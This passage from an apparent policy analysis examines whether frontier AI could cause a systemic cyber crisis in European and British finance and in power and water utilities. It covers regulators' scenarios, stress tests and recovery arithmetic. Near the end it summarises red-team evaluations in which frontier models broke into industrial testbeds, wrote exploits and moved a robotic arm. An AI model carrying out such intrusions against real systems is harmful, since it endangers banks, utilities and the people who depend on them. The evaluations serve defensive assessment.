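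This is plausible, because a depositor who can't tell which small banks have weak defences may decide to leave all of them. Such withdrawals would also put more deposits into a few large banks, whose failure would be harder to absorb.

In the next scenario, intelligence services from a few highly capable countries use AI models to break into most of the EU's large banks and financial authorities within three months and steal information. The banks notice oddities but generally dismiss them as noise. Payments continue as normal, while companies outside the EU use the stolen information to win tenders and market share. This would hardly count as systemic by the ESRB's own definition, since the financial system keeps working. But intruders who can read a bank's files may also be able to sabotage the bank by deleting them.

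The most severe scenario begins when a hostile state that is not among the top hacking powers obtains a fully working frontier model. Threat intelligence suggests that the state will target the defence industry, energy and water, but it breaks into payment, clearing and settlement systems and prepares a disinformation campaign. Fearing that the model will soon leak, the state attacks earlier than planned, then leaks the model so that criminals and activists can join in. The systems' backup arrangements are inadequate, and the damage to the EU's financial sector is severe and long-lasting.

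Only this last scenario ends in a full systemic crisis. For that to happen, the state has to get the model, the intelligence has to be mistaken, the operators have to miss the worst intrusions, the backups have to fail, and the public has to believe the disinformation. If these were independent and each had a 50% chance, all five would happen about 3% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because an attacker who can evade detection is also more likely to defeat the backups. It could also be far lower, because some of the five may be much less than 50% likely. The ESRB is probably right not to assign probabilities, but without them the scenarios only explain how a crisis could unfold and are not evidence that one is likely.

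All three scenarios also assume that the EU's banks or authorities lack proper access to frontier models. The ESRB wants the EU to secure such access, so the scenarios are partly an argument for its own recommendation.

### When a bank can't pay

Economists have studied how payment problems at one bank spread to others. Banks pay each other from accounts at the central bank, and they rely on money received during the day to make their own payments. Suppose a bank starts the day with $10 billion, expects to receive $40 billion and has to pay out $45 billion. It should end the day with $5 billion. If a large bank that owes it $15 billion can't send payments that day, it will be $10 billion short, even though nobody has attacked it.

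Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee simulated this problem in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2022). They used records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, and assumed that one of the five most active American banks could receive but not send payments for a day. The attacked bank then accumulates money that other banks were counting on. They counted another bank as impaired if its reserves were unusually low at the end of the day. On average, the attack impaired banks holding 38% of the assets in the rest of the network.

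That result assumes that the other banks carry on paying as usual. If they become nervous and hold on to their money, the payments not made can exceed two and a half times the country's daily GDP. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee also worked backwards from a badly impaired system and found that interruptions at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could be enough to cause it. A shared supplier is one way for many such banks to fail on the same day.

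A real attack, which disabled a technology supplier to American banks for several days, turned out much better. In *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft used confidential daily data to compare the supplier's customers with other banks. The customers sent fewer payments over Fedwire, even though the Federal Reserve gave them extra time. Banks with no connection to the supplier therefore received less money than they expected. Some of these banks drew down their reserves and others borrowed, either from the Federal Reserve or in the market. They kept making their own payments, so the disruption did not spread further.

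The simulation measured how short of money banks would be before anyone helped them, but in the real attack the Federal Reserve could help, partly because Fedwire was still running. The 38% figure is therefore a poor forecast of what an attack would do, but a reasonable guide to how much help the other banks might need.

### The day TARGET stopped

On 27 February 2025 two of the European Central Bank's own settlement services, T2 and T2S, failed. T2 handles large payments between banks, and T2S settles trades in securities. Both belong to TARGET, a group of services through which the euro area's banks settle more than €3 trillion a day, according to Reuters' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system* (2025). A defective hardware component disrupted T2S from 08:07 and T2 from 10:15, and neither could process anything for several hours, according to ESMA's *On the treatment of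 settlement fails* (2025).

The European Central Bank (ECB) at first thought the database was at fault and only later traced the problem to an infrastructure component, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong remedy. Switching to a second site bypasses a broken machine, but it may not help with a corrupted database, because the second site may already hold a copy.

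The ECB closed T2S's outside connections at 10:06 and reopened them at 18:20. It also moved the deadline for exchanging securities for cash from 16:00 to 22:00, as The Trade's *European trade settlement outage resolved after incident reverberates through market on Thursday* reports. The service lost most of its working hours, but the loss over the whole day was much smaller because banks could use the evening to catch up.

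The outage delayed salaries or welfare payments for thousands of people, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week*, although Reuters had reported on the night of the outage that ordinary bank customers were unaffected.

The outage supports the ESRB's premise about substitutes. The ECB had an emergency channel, but most of the day's business had to wait. It had also just finished overhauling its payment system and crisis management, on Deloitte's advice, after a series of outages in 2020 (TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025)). The longest lasted around 11 hours, according to Central Banking's *Eurozone's RTGS system suffers major outage*. Recovery in 2025 wasn't much faster, though the comparison is rough because the faults were different.

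Still, no financial crisis followed when the euro area went for hours without its main payment system, and no earlier cyber incident had caused one either. The IMF's *Global financial stability report, April 2024* (2024) said that cyber incidents had "thus far not been systemic". This record is the most natural objection to the ESRB's warning, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of such a crisis were 5% a year, there would still be more than a one-in-five chance of going thirty years without one. Nearly all of the record also predates AI models that can carry out long attacks.

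Judging by the near misses, people put up with a payment delay of several hours when they have no reason to doubt that their money is still there. An attack that damaged the records themselves would give them a reason. Britain's National Risk Register includes a scenario in which attackers overwrite data throughout financial infrastructure. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* reports that restoring the systems could take years, and that customers who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw their money in large numbers. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that any serious outage will cause a panic, but weak against the ESRB's worst case.

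### The IMF and the Financial Stability Board

The IMF reached a similar conclusion to the ESRB's in the same month, but with a different emphasis. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that the main danger is scale more than new kinds of attack, because AI lets attackers use familiar methods against many more targets in the same short period. If that is right, familiar defences are still useful. The paper recommends dividing networks into sections so that an intruder in one can't reach the rest, and preparing to recover when prevention fails. Both measures work equally well against human and automated intruders.

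Adrian and colleagues take some of their evidence on speed from CrowdStrike, which reported that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025. The average time an intruder needed to move from the first machine to others fell to 29 minutes. Adrian and colleagues call this a 65% reduction, but CrowdStrike had put the earlier average at 48 minutes, so the fall was about 40%. Neither the 89% figure nor the 29-minute figure separates the effect of AI from other changes in how attackers work.

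Adrian and colleagues also qualify the premise about shared technology, since they consider AI less effective against bespoke systems. A bank's decades-old ledger program may be unique, but the bank probably also runs common operating systems and open-source components around it, and an intruder can start there. They also think AI models can exploit old code in languages that few human attackers know, so obscurity protects less than it used to.

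Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, made a related case in a 28 August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation across 24 countries and jurisdictions. The Record reported that he called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" facing the global financial system. The press release, FSB (2026), describes cyber risk more narrowly as the most immediate concern about frontier AI, and includes separate warnings about government debt, private credit and investors' borrowing.

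Bailey wants firms to prepare for several of them failing at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed. A bank that meets this demanding standard can recover even if attackers have reached every working copy of its software, as NotPetya nearly did at Maersk, provided it still has an untouched copy of its data.

According to The Record, attackers had not widely exploited the many flaws that software makers had recently disclosed when Bailey's letter came out. The ESRB, whose data end on 1 June, had little information about real attacks, so it relied mostly on tests of what the models could do.

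The evidence since then is mixed. In October the IMF reported that in over 70% of cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to patch a flaw before attackers exploited it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The figure measures how quickly attackers exploit flaws, not how many attacks there are. If attackers exploit 200 flaws a year, a rise from 50% to 70% means software makers have almost no time to patch 40 more of them.

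Claudia Buch, who heads banking supervision at the ECB, told members of the European Parliament that attacks on euro area banks had increased considerably over the past year (Asharq Al-Awsat's *مسؤولة في «المركزي الأوروبي» تحذِّر من تصاعد الهجمات السيبرانية على بنوك المنطقة*). But in a November review, the ECB found that malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at these banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026. Most of the incidents had little impact, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks*. Both can be true if banks are stopping most of the additional attacks. There is good evidence that attacks on banks have increased, but not yet that successful attacks are overlapping in the way the ESRB fears.

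The IMF's October report names a major cyberattack as one of three possible triggers for market turmoil, along with a fall in AI-related shares and a jump in government bond yields. The IMF writes that these risks "by themselves do not necessarily threaten financial stability" but that other weaknesses could amplify them, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. In an IMF stress test of an AI slowdown combined with trouble in bond markets, banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up with weak capital, up from 18% in the 2025 test. An attack would do more harm if it hit while these banks were already losing money.

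This is a helpful correction to the ESRB's scenarios, which mention market conditions only briefly, but it doesn't cover payment outages. Capital lets a bank absorb losses but can't restart a payment system, so a long enough outage at a system like TARGET could cause a crisis even among solvent banks.

Another objection is that the danger might pass without much intervention, since the ESRB itself expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. The ESRB replies in its warning that the benefits will arrive gradually over the next few years, and that banks have to get through a risky transition first. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, similarly says the balance could shift towards attackers "at least in the short term" (cash.ch's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI*).

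That is a reasonable answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the ESRB's suggestion, in the same warning, that systemic cyber risk could rise permanently. Both could be true if attacks eventually succeed less often but hit more firms at once when they do, though the ESRB doesn't make that argument. If the danger is mostly temporary, the most valuable measures are those that banks can put in place within months, such as offline backups and practised manual procedures, since replacing old computer systems may take as long as the transition.

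### What the ECB asked banks to do

On the day the ESRB published its warning, the ECB sent Buch's letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) to the chief executives of the euro area's most important banks. The ECB gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines. Buch also told the banks to fix weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including in the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test.

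In the short term, she wants banks to protect the systems that outsiders can reach, patch faster, watch their networks more closely and check whether their suppliers can keep up. Longer-term measures include replacing obsolete technology, dividing up networks and improving recovery. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027.

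Buch advises banks to assume that attackers will get through their outer defences. Yet the letter puts recovery last among its six areas and treats it as a longer-term measure, which is odd because a bank that expects a break-in should find out now how long it would take to rebuild its payment systems. The letter does recommend exercises that cover fast, high-volume attacks and the loss of a cloud provider, and the Bank of England has run tests of this kind.

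The other weakness is that each bank writes its own plan, although the ESRB considers defensive efforts by individual firms insufficient. The ECB's planned comparison of all the plans could partly compensate for this. If forty banks each name the same cloud company as their fallback, every plan may look sensible on its own, and only someone who reads all forty will see that the banks depend on the same company. Buch promised to share the conclusions with the banks, and after the deadline she said the ECB would pass on good practice once it had reviewed the plans.

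The ECB's latest annual review found weaknesses in cybersecurity or other technology at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The 92% is less alarming than it sounds, because supervisors who examine a large bank closely will nearly always find some weakness. The poor scores are more worrying, since they reflect a judgment about how well a bank manages the problem overall.

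The EU's supervisory agencies have since suggested how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI-enabled attacks. According to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*, they have also begun asking technology vendors how they handle the risks, and will use the answers to decide what to supervise next. Questioning vendors brings supervisors closer to the shared suppliers that a single bank has little influence over.

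In its November review, the ECB called for banks, technology companies and authorities to coordinate their preparations, which should include telling customers to hold "sufficient cash" in case an attack hits their bank (CNA). Cash is one of the few ways to pay that doesn't depend on the bank's computers, but cash machines do depend on them, so customers would need to withdraw it before the attack.

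## The Bank of England's tests of how finance would recover

The Bank of England has built a programme of stress tests for events that could leave banks unable to pay their customers. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for dangers to the British financial system as a whole, has had firms work through scenarios involving corrupted payment records, an attack on settlement and, in 2026, the failure of a cloud provider.

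### From a vital service to a workaround

The method starts from a service that the economy needs, such as payments, regardless of which firms provide it. The next step is to set an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption that people can bear without serious harm. The Bank then describes a scenario in which the service has already been disrupted, and the firms work out who would be harmed and when. They then check whether they could restore the service, or find a way around the failure, before the disruption exceeds the tolerance.

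Suppose a bank becomes unable to send payments at 9am on the last Friday of the month. By noon, families who are moving house are waiting outside homes they can't pay for. By 6pm, when payments stop for the weekend, 300,000 employees of the bank's business customers still haven't been paid, and some of them run out of money over the weekend. Serious harm begins at about 6pm, so the tolerance should be set there. If the bank needs 14 hours to restore its systems, it will miss that deadline by five hours. If its staff can send 2,000 payments an hour by hand, they will send 18,000 by 6pm, and someone should have decided beforehand which ones. An estimate of the bank's expected losses would not show the five-hour gap or the need for a priority list.

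British regulators also require firms to set tolerances for disruption to their own important services. A firm's tolerance can differ from the FPC's, because a two-day outage at a small bank may cause serious problems for its customers without harming the financial system.

In March 2021, the FPC set a tolerance for payments under which firms should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible disruption. The committee revised the tolerance two years later based on its 2022 test, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

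### Wages sent to thieves, 2022

In the 2022 scenario, an attacker helped by an insider changed payee details at two firms at once to redirect payments (Financial Institutions News, 2023). The FPC wanted to involve the firms that matter most to the payments chain, according to FStech's *UK banks to face tougher BoE ‘cyber stress test’*. Taking part was voluntary, and smaller firms also received invitations. The test had no pass mark and was a desktop exercise (Bank of England, *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test*), so firms modelled and discussed the attack without switching anything off.

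If payment data is corrupted but the computers still work, a bank can send everyone's wages by the end-of-day deadline, but some will go to thieves. Suppose the average wage is £2,000 and 200 of the 300,000 payee records are false, but nobody knows which. Paying everyone would lose £400,000, which is probably better than leaving nearly 300,000 people unpaid. If 60,000 records were false, paying everyone would lose £120 million. The bank may not know how many records are false when the payments are due, so one aim of the test was to see how quickly firms could work out what kind of disruption they faced.

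The FPC's 2023 revision kept the end-of-day deadline but accepted that meeting it could sometimes do more damage to financial stability than missing it. In those cases, firms need ways to mitigate the harm from late payments. The Bank distinguishes mitigation from contingency plans, which get the payment through by another route. Mitigation helps the person who is still waiting, for example by giving them credit until their wages arrive. It is often more useful than a contingency plan when data is corrupt, because the second route would also send the money to the wrong account.

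The test also showed that firms need to coordinate, because one firm's attempt to contain an attack can hurt others. The revised tolerance is more sensible than the original but will be harder for supervisors to enforce, because a bank that misses the deadline through poor preparation can now argue that it was protecting financial stability.

### When to disconnect, 2024

The 2024 test moved to wholesale services, which financial firms use to settle large transactions with each other. Providers and users of these services modelled the operational, financial and confidence effects of an attack, according to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* describes three variations of the scenario: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer attack.

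Whether an attack is suspected or confirmed matters because the other firms have to decide whether to disconnect. Suppose 40 banks use a settlement service that may have an intruder. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that malware will reach it through the connection and cost it £50 million, an expected loss of £5 million. Disconnecting for a day costs each bank £1 million, so all 40 disconnect and settlement stops, even though malware probably wasn't going to reach them. As in a bank run, each decision is reasonable, but together they cause the failure that everyone feared.

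The Bank proposes working out what disconnection involves, so that firms can keep some connections open depending on the risk. For example, a bank might close email and remote access to the affected firm but still accept settlement instructions after extra checks. If that cuts the chance of infection to 1%, the expected loss falls to £500,000 and staying connected becomes cheaper. Somebody has to design the narrower connection in advance, because engineers are unlikely to manage it during an attack.

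Workarounds are scarcer in wholesale finance. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) says the services are so complex and tailored that another provider may be unable to take them over. Firms may therefore have to choose which transactions go first. The FCA confirmed how its principle of treating customers fairly applies when a firm prioritises transactions that protect financial stability. This helps a bank like the one in the example, which has time for 18,000 payments while 300,000 people wait.

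Participants were good at modelling scenarios and responding to them. The most worrying finding was that, about three years after the FPC had set its tolerance, they still didn't fully understand it or how disruption to their own services could turn into financial instability.

### A cloud provider fails, 2026

The Bank has since renamed the exercise the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, or CORST, and widened it beyond payments and settlement. It invites all systemic firms to take part in rotation, though participation is still voluntary. Organisations the Bank doesn't regulate join as observers and advisers. The 2026 test, which began in April, covers the failure of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. The Bank expects to publish the findings in summer 2027.

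The Bank matched the scenario to SIMEX26, the financial industry's simulation. In October the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which firms and authorities prepare for disruption together, rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Firms have months to work out the effects in a stress test, while in a simulation people must make decisions within a few hours with incomplete information, so the two can reveal different mistakes.

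A bank can send engineers to its own servers, but when a cloud company fails, it mostly has to wait. The Bank of England and the FCA asked 196 financial firms about their use of AI, and the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships they reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Firms described many of these relationships as critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. The survey covers suppliers of AI systems, so it is only indirect evidence about the computers that run payments. Even a tested plan for leaving is of limited use in a sudden outage, because moving a large system can take months.

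Switching to a fallback already set up with another cloud company is much faster, but it may not work for every bank at once. If three companies each serve 30 banks and one fails, the other two must each take on 15 more, increasing their banking work by 50% in an afternoon. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November the Bank cited recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on one provider.

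### What faster recovery can do

The case for all this preparation is partly arithmetic. If attacks become more frequent, firms can keep the total disruption constant by recovering faster:

average number of firms down = number of firms × outages per firm per year × length of an outage in years.

If 100 firms each have two day-long outages a year, the average number down at any moment is 100 × 2 × 1/365, or 0.55. If AI triples the number of successful attacks, the average rises to 1.64. If the firms then cut their recovery time from a day to eight hours, it returns to 0.55. Real banks have far fewer outages, but the calculation works the same way at any outage rate.

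The average doesn't show how many firms are down at the same time. With 5% spare capacity, as in the earlier example of a hundred banks that cover for one another, the system can cope with four failures but not five. The table shows how long five or more of the 100 firms would be down at once.

| Outages per firm per year | Cause | Average number of firms down | Time with five or more down, per year |
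|---|---|---|---|
| 2, each lasting a day | Independent | 0.55 | 2 hours |
| 6, each lasting a day | Independent | 1.64 | 220 hours |
| 6, each lasting eight hours | Independent | 0.55 | 2 hours |
| 2, each lasting a day | One shared supplier | 0.55 | 48 hours |
| 6, each lasting eight hours | One shared supplier | 0.55 | 48 hours |

When outages are independent, faster recovery helps even more than the average number of firms down suggests. Tripling the attacks increases the time with five or more firms down at once about a hundredfold, and eight-hour recovery reverses the whole increase. But when a shared supplier causes the outages, all 100 firms go down together for 48 hours a year, although the average is still 0.55. Faster recovery shortens each of these failures, which may be enough to get payments through before the end of the day, but they still happen six times a year instead of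 twice.

A shared failure also makes eight-hour recovery much harder. Suppose a supplier can restore ten customers a day. A bank that fails alone is back within a day, but if 100 banks fail together, the last one waits ten days. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) includes a scenario in which suppliers can't support all their affected clients at once. Recovery times that firms measure individually are therefore too optimistic for the most important events, those in which many firms fail together.

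Firms also have to clear the payments that built up while they were down. If that takes two hours however long the outage lasts, a day-long outage causes 26 hours of disruption and an eight-hour one causes ten. To offset a tripling of attacks, firms would then have to restore their systems in six hours and 40 minutes.

### What AI has changed so far

Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI on 15 May 2026. In the text on the FCA website, they wrote that the models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, and do so faster and at lower cost. The statement covers governance, managing vulnerabilities, outside suppliers, protection, and response and recovery. Most of the advice was familiar. The main change was that firms should be able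 to fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where it helps, and that boards should understand the threat well enough to fund this work.

In its July report, the Bank set out three ways the danger could develop. In the best case, defenders stay ahead and the number of unrepaired flaws remains roughly stable. In the middle case, large financial firms defend themselves well, but smaller suppliers, common software, or the energy and telecoms networks fail and take several firms down together. In the worst case, attackers quickly obtain much better models, firms adapt too slowly, and the number of unrepaired flaws rises sharply. Firms must patch much more often in all three cases, and the Bank does not give probabilities for them.

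The intermediate scenario is the most useful for designing tests. Large banks can afford to improve their defences, and supervisors already examine them closely, so the remaining risk should shift towards companies that neither the banks nor the supervisors control.

The Bank also thinks AI changes what counts as a severe but plausible scenario, because fast, large and simultaneous disruption has become more credible. A bank that stayed within its tolerance in a 2025 exercise might fail the same exercise if two of its suppliers were also down.

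In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking ability to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the next two years, according to Business Quarter. This figure reflects expectations rather than experience, and it does not separate moderate from high. Before the latest models appeared, 82% of respondents to a separate Bank survey in the first half of 2026 named cyber-attack among the five biggest risks to the financial system.

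There are some signs that attacks are increasing, but one bad month is weak evidence of a trend. Firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*. The previous peak in an 18-month period was about 25, in May.

AI can also force a firm to choose between containing an attack and keeping a service running. *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes recent attacks in which AI agents collected login details and tried them on many systems in parallel. The victim has to cancel those details before the agents can use them, but its own programs may need the same details to run. Cancelling them, or taking systems offline, can push a service past its impact tolerance even if the attacker does nothing more.

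The Bank's next tests will deal with AI directly. Business Quarter reports that the Bank announced in its November stability report that the 2027 stress test will include a frontier AI scenario, which will examine how individual firms and the whole sector restore their services. The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 in which the authorities will practise responding to several AI-related incidents at once. That exercise is overdue, since 100 banks could each have a good plan and still all need the same few officials at the same time.

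### Rebuilding from nothing

In July the Bank was still asking whether some systems needed a stronger way to recover, such as a "bare metal rebuild" in an isolated environment. The Paypers reports that, under draft guidance British regulators published on 19 November, firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without using backups that attackers may have compromised.

In a normal recovery, engineers restart a server or switch to a second site, and the login system, network and backup software still work. They cannot rely on any of these if an intruder has had an administrator's password for a month. A bare-metal rebuild therefore starts with empty machines on a separate network. Engineers install operating systems from trusted copies, then the system that controls who may log in, then the databases and payment programs. They check the data and reconnect to other firms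 last. They also have to fix the weakness the attacker used, or the rebuilt system will be as vulnerable as the old one.

Rebuilding is slow. Maersk needed ten days after NotPetya, even with an intact copy of its directory. A large bank that had practised might be much quicker, but finishing the same day would be a very good result. A rebuild is therefore unlikely to meet the FPC's tolerance for payments, even if the bank needs it to survive.

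The other option in the July report, a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service, fits the tolerance better. It could be a small separate system that holds each customer's balance from the previous night and approves purchases of up to £100. The bank would lose some money to customers who had already spent their balance, but most people could buy food and petrol during the rebuild. The stand-in must run on different software from the main system, or the same flaw could disable both.

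Neither option repairs corrupted data. Suppose an attacker has been altering a bank's records for ten days before anyone notices. The last clean copy is ten days old, so the bank has to load it and reprocess ten days of transactions, leaving out the false ones. If it can process five days' worth in a day while one new day's worth arrives, the backlog shrinks by four days' worth each day and the bank catches up in two and a half days. That assumes it can tell which transactions are false. Keeping backups offline protects the old copy but doesn't help the bank identify the false transactions, and that could well take longer than the rest of the recovery.

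### What the tests can miss

Because the tests are voluntary, the firms that take part may be better prepared than those that stay away. The Bank reduces this problem by inviting every systemic firm in turn, but each test still leaves out some important firms. Making the tests compulsory, with a pass mark, would give firms a reason to hide their problems, and an exploratory test depends on people admitting that a plan wouldn't work.

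The tests are also slow. About 15 months will pass between the launch of the 2026 test and the publication of its findings. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about ninefold between launch and publication. This growth matters less for a test of recovery than for a test of defences, because a bank without its cloud provider faces much the same problems whatever caused the failure. It matters more for the 2027 scenario, which requires a guess about how fast and how widely an AI-enabled attack would spread.

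Each test also covers only the scenario its organisers chose. A bank that prepares for the loss of its cloud provider may be no better prepared for a flaw in the software that checks passwords. Participants in a desktop exercise generally know more than they would in a real incident. During the TARGET outage in 2025, the European Central Bank at first blamed the wrong component, a mistake that is hard to make when the organisers have described the fault. The 2022 and 2024 tests did leave room for such confusion by asking firms to identify the disruption or decide what to do about a suspected attack.

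The Bank has a more realistic test called CBEST, in which testers imitate real attacks on a firm to see how well it protects itself, detects them and responds. The 2025 review of CBEST results found that poor detection was a common weakness, according to ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*. This is worrying because good detection could catch GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at breaking in than at avoiding notice. The Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do, but each test still covers only one firm. The Bank can't shut down many banks at once to see what happens, so its tests of the whole system rely on people's accounts of what they would do.

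### Old rules, applied faster

In November, British regulators decided against new rules. Their draft guidance explains how existing requirements apply to cyber risk, and firms can comment until 26 February 2027. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that firms had asked for clarity and that "our response shouldn't always be more rules", according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*.

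Other countries have made the same choice. The Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors, reviewed policy responses in *When machines attack* (2026). It found that authorities were strengthening existing frameworks for cyber risk and resilience rather than writing separate ones for AI, and were placing more emphasis on quick decisions, faster patching and better recovery. In its view, the foundations of cyber resilience still hold, but AI requires firms to carry out established practices much faster and more intensively. The EU's supervisory agencies have also chosen to clarify their expectations rather than write new rules, according to GRC Report's *EU Financial Regulators Warn Frontier AI Is Compressing the Time Between Vulnerability*.

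This is a reasonable way to begin, because new legislation could take years and a rule written around the models of 2026 might be obsolete before it took effect. A&O Shearman also expects the guidance to influence how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps to protect their firms. But the Institute's review shows only that authorities agree on an approach, not that the approach is sufficient.

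Its main limitation is that most of the existing rules apply to one firm at a time. A senior manager can be held responsible for their own bank's backups, but not for the 99 other banks that use the same cloud company. To address this, Britain has a regime that lets regulators directly oversee critical third parties, the outside suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms at once. In July the Bank was still stressing the importance of putting that regime into operation.

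## Power and water: laboratory tests and real intrusions

In the Bank of England's intermediate scenario, an energy or telecoms network fails and brings down several financial firms. Banks can do very little to prevent that. Power companies and water utilities rely on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Hackers disrupted OT at a fair number of utilities in 2026, but there is much less evidence that AI helped them.

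### Computers that run pumps

Much of this equipment runs on programmable logic controllers, which are small, sturdy computers that read sensors and switch machines on and off. A controller at a water tower might start a pump when the level falls below 60% and stop it at 95%. Operators usually watch many controllers through SCADA software, which displays their readings and sends them commands.

An industrial controller may run for twenty years, compared with perhaps five for an office laptop, and patching it can mean stopping the plant. If a plant stops for maintenance once a year, a patch released at a random time waits six months on average. TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'* reports that 42% of the flaws the security firm Securin found across US water equipment have no fix. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026),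 industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected messages, so even a failed attack may disrupt a plant.

Attacks on power and water systems can also cause physical damage. A bank that misses a day's payments can usually send them the next day, but a utility can't fix a burst pipe or a burnt-out motor by restoring data from a backup.

Differences between plants help the defender. Two water plants of the same size may have different controllers, pumps and pipes, so an attacker who wants to cause a particular kind of damage has to learn how each plant works. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers research by the security company Kaspersky, which expects this barrier to weaken because industrial firms are describing their engineering problems to public AI models. Those conversations would weaken it only if AI companies train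 on them, but models can learn a good deal from published manuals regardless.

Utilities are also supposed to keep their control networks separate from their office networks, but many don't. Dragos, an industrial security company, reports in *Launched* that it found poor separation in 81% of its assessments. Its clients may not be typical, but the figure is too high to assume that any given utility has separated its networks. Manual operation is a more dependable protection. Staff who can open a valve by hand can keep water flowing without the controller, though this takes more people and they need to have practised.

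### What the models did in the laboratory

In October 2026 Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, reported a test of frontier models on an isolated copy of a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a testbed with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models received the network boundaries but no engineering documents or guidance on the equipment.

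The models met all eight goals Booz Allen had set. They mapped the network, wrote working exploits, took over the control-room screens and eventually moved the robotic arm. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The rules required the models to stop for human approval before anything physical happened, so the test doesn't show a model causing physical effects entirely on its own.

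Firewalls, divisions between parts of the network and security software on individual machines slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. The models often found another route. Slowing an intruder still helps a lot if someone is on duty to respond to the alarm, and a setting that staff can change only at the machine is hard for a remote attacker to get around.

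The testbed also had a common-mode weakness, a single gateway with live connections to 14 devices in both parts of the plant, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could reach all 14. A real plant may have a similar gateway, because operators find it convenient to watch everything from one place.

Help Net Security notes that the models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster, completing work that used to take several specialists days. Meeting a goal shows that a model can do a task, but not how often it would succeed or whether it would at a different plant.

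Frenos, another industrial security company, tested planning on a larger scale. Its researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps to particular objectives. Sabin reports that the study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at complete attack plans. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models did so in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model reached 5.2%.

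Frenos did not name the models, which makes these results hard to interpret. A model may score badly because it refuses to help, so the wide gap between supposedly comparable models could reflect refusals as much as ability. No open-weight model scored above 36.2%, so the three best must be closed models, and their makers can still restrict who uses them.

Carrying out an attack also takes much more than a plan. The researchers could check which plans were good, but an attacker with ten plans for a real water plant may have to try one to find out whether it works, and a failed attempt can alert the staff. However, Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said the models worked with a fairly simple set-up and might have done better with more sophisticated tools.

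Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit from alarming results. The AI Security Institute, which has no such interest, saw a later version of Claude Mythos Preview complete the institute's industrial range, a seven-step attack that Folkerts and colleagues describe. This makes the direction of the companies' results believable, even if the exact rates are uncertain. In July, the US Energy Department's cybersecurity office (CESER, 2026) announced a testbed for evaluating AI models in power systems, which could provide more evidence from outside the industry.

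### What hackers did to real utilities

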